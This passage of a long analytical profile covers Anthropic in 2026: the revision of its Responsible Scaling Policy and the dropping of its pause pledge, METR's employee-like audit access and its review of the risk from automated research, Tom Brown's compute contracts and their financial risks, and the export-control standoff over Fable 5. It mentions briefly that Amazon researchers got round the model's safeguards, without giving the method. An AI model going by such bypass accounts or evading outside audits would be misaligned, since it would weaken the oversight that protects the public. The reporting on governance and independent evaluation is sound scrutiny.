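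Testing also got harder, as Joseph had expected. By February 2026 Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research. But it admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

### Version 3 and the commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which ended the company's commitment to pause. The original policy had committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, and GovAI notes that the policy's core elements survived through version 2.2. Anthropic told Business Insider that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause", according to the news site Firstpost. It instead offered roadmaps with public safety goals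 and regular risk reports covering all its deployed models.

Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite was meant to keep what had worked and make its decisions more open to scrutiny. It also cited competition, the lack of effective regulation and the industry's failure to agree on the risks. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). According to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026), Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense.

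Joseph had made much the same argument in 2024 against people who wanted the whole industry to pause at once, saying that only the most careful companies would do it. But he made an exception for a pause backed by tests that showed catastrophic abilities and by failed attempts to make the model safe. The old policy committed Anthropic to stopping in that case, unless it invoked the last-resort clause about competitors. In Version 3, Anthropic used the argument about competitors as a reason to drop the commitment altogether.

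The critics think a safety promise matters only when it becomes hard to keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now think no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. The site Mentat points out that Anthropic made the change during record fundraising, not in a crisis. It also says that the new policy requires a pause only if Anthropic judges itself to be leading the race. This condition addresses the worry about reckless rivals, since a leader has some room to slow down, but it leaves Anthropic to decide whether it is in the lead.

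The change does not clearly meet Joseph's test for losing trust. Plenty of people thought Anthropic's reasons were sensible, and the protections against biological and chemical weapons stayed. The change is harder to reconcile with his answer to Wiblin, who had described almost this situation, with rivals continuing and the government not helping. Joseph's answer was to pause and make the case publicly. The checks he listed dealt with someone quietly ignoring the policy, and they did little to stop the company from openly rewriting it. Neither Joseph nor Brown appears to have commented publicly on version 3.

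Anthropic had updated the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought best. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates version 3.4 to 8 July.

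Anthropic has met some of its new goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes one, an internal system meant to find ways round its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as hundreds of outside bounty hunters combined. Anthropic finished the system in October, almost three months early. It also plans to have a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

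In November Anthropic did slow down. Besides delaying pretraining, it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so a delay for safety, at least a short one, does not have to alarm investors. In the essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

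### METR as outside auditor

In October 2026, Anthropic began to set up the outside auditor that Joseph had wanted. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a team from METR, one of the first groups to promote policies like the RSP, access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

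Anthropic cannot veto their reports. It can require cuts in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR takes no payment for the work and no donations from AI companies or their employees. 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that critics still see possible conflicts of interest. They point to the failures of financial auditing and want stronger government regulation.

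METR was already reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before it had this access. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of the February report about AI automating research, and expected Anthropic to update the public version. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In Joseph's terms, Anthropic may have passed a yellow line without recognising it. According to Techkoll's AI-written news item *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported two weeks later that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP.

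Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the cuts. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it could not provide the full report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

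## Brown's compute deals and his role in Washington, 2023 to 2026

Brown is responsible for ordering Anthropic's chips, which the company must pay for even if it delays a training run. He has to decide which accelerators to use, where the electricity will come from and how many years ahead to commit, usually before anyone knows how many customers Anthropic will have.

Brown has worked on getting compute for Anthropic in some form since 2021. According to Summify's transcript of an August 2025 interview, he told Y Combinator's Lightcone podcast that his two main projects in the company's first year were getting the compute to train a model and the training software.

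Rahul Patil joined from the payments company Stripe in 2025 as chief technology officer, in charge of engineering across product, compute, infrastructure, inference (running finished models for users), data science and security. His formal role overlaps with Brown's, but Brown seems to secure the chips and power while Patil runs the engineers who make them dependable for customers. When it announced his appointment, Anthropic described McCandlish, a founder and Patil's predecessor, as "continuing to lead pretraining", so Joseph evidently shares the direction of that work with him.

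### Several kinds of chip

In 2025 Anthropic ran Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Brown said on the podcast that this was "a ton of extra work", because the company had to split its performance engineers between the platforms. In return, it could buy from all three when no single supplier had enough, and match chips to jobs, since some are better for training and others for inference. But every extra platform makes good software harder to write. Brown said OpenAI had moved from TPUs to GPUs partly because the GPU software was better and let people try ideas faster.

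Anthropic has since added AMD's chips and built what it calls an orchestration layer, a program that assigns work to particular chips and cloud providers. The company says this took years of investment and makes it less dependent on any one supplier (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It also invests in its own compilers, the programs that translate code for each chip, according to Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, which summarizes another interview.

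### How much to buy, and when

Brown said in 2025 that spending on compute for advanced AI was growing about threefold a year, and that in 2026 the build-out would be bigger than either the Apollo program or the Manhattan Project. He thought that rate was settled for 2026 but not for 2027. He expected power to be the biggest bottleneck, especially in the United States, where Anthropic wanted to build. When asked whether the solution was renewables or nuclear power, he said both.

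Growth this fast makes forecasting errors expensive. A company that expects demand to triple every year will order nine times its present capacity for two years ahead. If demand only doubles each year, it needs four times, and five-ninths of what it bought has no customers. If it plans for doubling and demand triples, it turns away five-ninths of the business. Researchers can use spare chips for experiments, but the company still has to pay for them, and a large enough bill could ruin it. A company that is short of chips loses customers to its rivals, but that is easier to survive.

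Anthropic's known mistakes have mostly been building or buying too little capacity. It had a version of Claude running in Slack about nine months before ChatGPT came out, but it was unsure whether to launch a product and put off building the systems to serve one. Brown thinks it hesitated too long. In 2026, demand for its Claude Code and Cowork products surprised the company and sent it rushing to make cloud deals, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* records that its annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by early April. A company that had planned for revenue to triple over a year would not have had enough chips for it to triple in about three months.

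Companies now measure these purchases in gigawatts of electrical power. SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, where Anthropic rents capacity, has more than 220,000 GPUs on 300 megawatts, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. That is about 1.4 kilowatts for each one. At that rate:

1 gigawatt / 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 700,000 accelerators

Suppose that each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and that 40% of this goes into useful training arithmetic:

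700,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations a second

One gigawatt would then repeat GPT-3's training in about 19 minutes. Most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which one gigawatt would complete in about four days. Real training runs use fewer chips for longer, but final runs can't account for purchases of ten gigawatts or more. Most of the capacity must go to customers and to the experiments and reinforcement learning that Kaplan described.

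### The agreements

Amazon first invested in Anthropic in September 2023, and Anthropic agreed to train models on Amazon's chips. Anthropic's compute deals became much larger from October 2025, when it said it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs.

The table lists the main agreements after that. The Microsoft, Google and Amazon entries come from AllMind and from InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, and the SpaceX total comes from Forlini. The AMD entry comes from Forkast, the Fluidstack and Nscale entries from The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal*, the Hut 8 entry from Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude*, and the TeraWulf entry from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

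| Date | Partner | Chips and capacity | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Fluidstack | Data centres | $50 billion |
| 18 November 2025 | Microsoft and Nvidia | Nvidia chips in Microsoft's cloud | $30 billion |
| 6 April 2026 | Google and Broadcom | TPUs, about 3.5 or 5 gigawatts | Undisclosed |
| 20 April 2026 | Amazon | Trainium, up to 5 gigawatts | Over $100 billion in ten years |
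| May to October 2026 | SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029 |
| By July 2026 | TeraWulf | About 401 megawatts in Kentucky | Twenty-year lease |
| 2026 | AMD | MI450 chips, 2 gigawatts | Undisclosed |
| 2026 | Nscale | 460 megawatts in West Virginia | $45 billion (reported) |
| 2026 | Hut 8 | Nvidia GPUs, about 350 megawatts in Texas | $35 billion (reported) |

The two figures for Google and Broadcom come from sources that disagree. InterCapital gives about 3.5 gigawatts for 2027 to 2031, while *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) gives 5 gigawatts, following Anthropic's funding announcement.

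Several of these figures are upper limits. Anthropic has committed to spend $100 billion with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity. Amazon invested $5 billion immediately and will add up to $20 billion only if Anthropic reaches certain milestones. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion. The first SpaceX contract totals $45 billion if it runs for the full three years at $1.25 billion a month. But either side can cancel it on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so less than $4 billion is committed at any time.

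The Information counted $517 billion of Anthropic's deals in the 11 months from October 2025. They cover 14.8 gigawatts, plus one or two that an anonymous source says Anthropic had reserved earlier, according to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026). The total is plausible, since Reuters saw a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus with a figure of at least $518 billion, spread over a decade and six partners and largely impossible to cancel, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. But the contracts vary widely in price. They cost about $35 billion a gigawatt on average, while the Amazon agreement works out at about $20 billion and the Nscale and Hut 8 agreements at about $100 billion, presumably because the contracts differ in length and in how much of the equipment they include.

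The total has grown since. In its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic put its commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion. Of this, $417 billion was for contracts starting in 2026 and 2027, and the rest for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. Forlini says the $417 billion in contracts was signed on 31 December 2025, which can't be right for all of it, because the Amazon and SpaceX agreements came later. An amendment on 10 November listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of that falls after 2030.

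Some of the new leases are part of a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which outside partners find the land and power and manage the data centres. Anthropic rents the compute from them for $125.2 billion over five years.

Brown leads the compute team, but coverage generally credits these agreements to the company, so his part in each is unclear.

### Hiring for chips and data centres

By July 2026 Anthropic had recruited Microsoft's president of AI platform and Meta's former leader of data centre construction (Haranas, 2026, *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*). That month Tom Blomfield, who co-founded the digital bank Monzo, took leave from Y Combinator to work on compute with Brown. Blomfield's career had been in consumer products and finance, but Constantin (2026) argues in *Monzo founder Tom Blomfield joins Anthropic* that compute has become as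 much a commercial problem as an engineering one.

Amir Salek, a founder of Google's custom chip programme, followed in August. He had delivered the first seven generations of TPU, and he now reports to James Bradbury on the compute team. Anthropic has begun hiring for its own chip business, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026). In October it also hired Google's head of data centre design, according to Udinmwen's *Google's head of data center design has jumped ship to Anthropic* (2026). Having its own chips and data centres could eventually make Anthropic less dependent on its suppliers, but designing a competitive chip usually takes years.

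### Objections to commitments on this scale

Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. That is nearly $18 billion a quarter, more than Anthropic's entire revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, so its revenue was about twice its compute spending. If the whole $70.7 billion is for compute, keeping that ratio would take about $146 billion of revenue over the 12 months, and revenue would have to grow by about a third every quarter. It grew by 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considered a poor result by Anthropic's standards.

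Some of the financing depends on the same growth. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and Broadcom can finance up to $42 billion of chip rent through notes at 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic drew the full $42 billion at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. A slump in demand could therefore cut Anthropic's revenue and funding together while its debt kept growing.

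Outsiders would also struggle to tell who bears the losses. A separate company has borrowed about $35 billion to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, of which both sides disclose only four by name. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, which the prospectus doesn't name.

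Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. The cash alone would cover the coming year's obligations almost twice. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. That is reasonable for the next year or two, but the payments after that depend on revenue Anthropic has yet to earn.

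Anthropic's dependence on its suppliers is harder to solve with money. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, invest in it, use its models and compete with it. Anthropic warns investors that these companies could put their own needs first and learn about its business from its orders. Using several kinds of chip helps if one supplier fails, but not much if all of them run short. The chip analyst Dylan Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic and OpenAI were taking as much as 40 to 50% of the following year's compute, which leaves little spare capacity elsewhere. But suppliers that have built for a customer as large as Anthropic would find it hard to replace.

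The investors among them also have little formal control. The holders of Anthropic's non-voting shares are mainly strategic business partners. The seven co-founders, including Brown, will share 50.1% of the vote on most matters through a joint company.

These bills also affect safety. The November delay postponed pretraining, but the chips could do other work in the meantime. If Anthropic had to take its best models off the market, it would have less revenue to pay for the same chips. In June 2026 the government forced it to withdraw them for almost three weeks.

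### The export-control talks

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as a safer version of Mythos, a model whose hacking ability it had judged too dangerous for the public. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest suppliers and investors, found a way round the safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on a call with White House officials about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, attributes this account to two unnamed people familiar with Amazon. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that other companies' models worried him too. Amazon had set off the crisis, apparently without meaning to.

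The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models. An unnamed source familiar with Anthropic said the company had no earlier warning and was given 90 minutes to comply. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access as an export even inside the United States, so Anthropic decided the order amounted to a ban and withdrew both models. Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad because of a dispute over the company's contract with the Pentagon.

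Amodei took part in the first talks. *Anthropic’s White House Negotiations Are Reportedly On Track* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wired report that Amodei had left the talks by 24 June, and that Brown and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, were speaking for the company. An anonymous person on the calls told Wired that Brown "is not being a weirdo like Dario and can actually engage". Other unnamed sources complained that Amodei had not listened well.

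The government lifted the controls by 1 July, and Anthropic restored the models. Brown may well have helped. He had common ground with the administration, since he had described getting more data centres built in the United States as one of Anthropic's biggest policy goals. But the only evidence that his manner made the difference is a few anonymous remarks made while the negotiations were still under way. The administration also had other reasons to settle, because the order had set off a fierce argument among security experts, American officials and foreign governments.

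In August Anthropic appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its first chief global affairs officer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*), so diplomacy of this kind now has a permanent head.

Brown continued to appear in public with the administration. In early September he held an on-stage conversation with Lutnick in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, less than three months after Lutnick had issued the order against Anthropic. Brown argued that AI would matter more than the industrial revolution, which he said had transformed society but concerned human bodies, while "the main thing is our minds". He added that Anthropic wanted the change to go well for everyone. IANS quotes him at length on his career and the speed of progress, but not on export controls.
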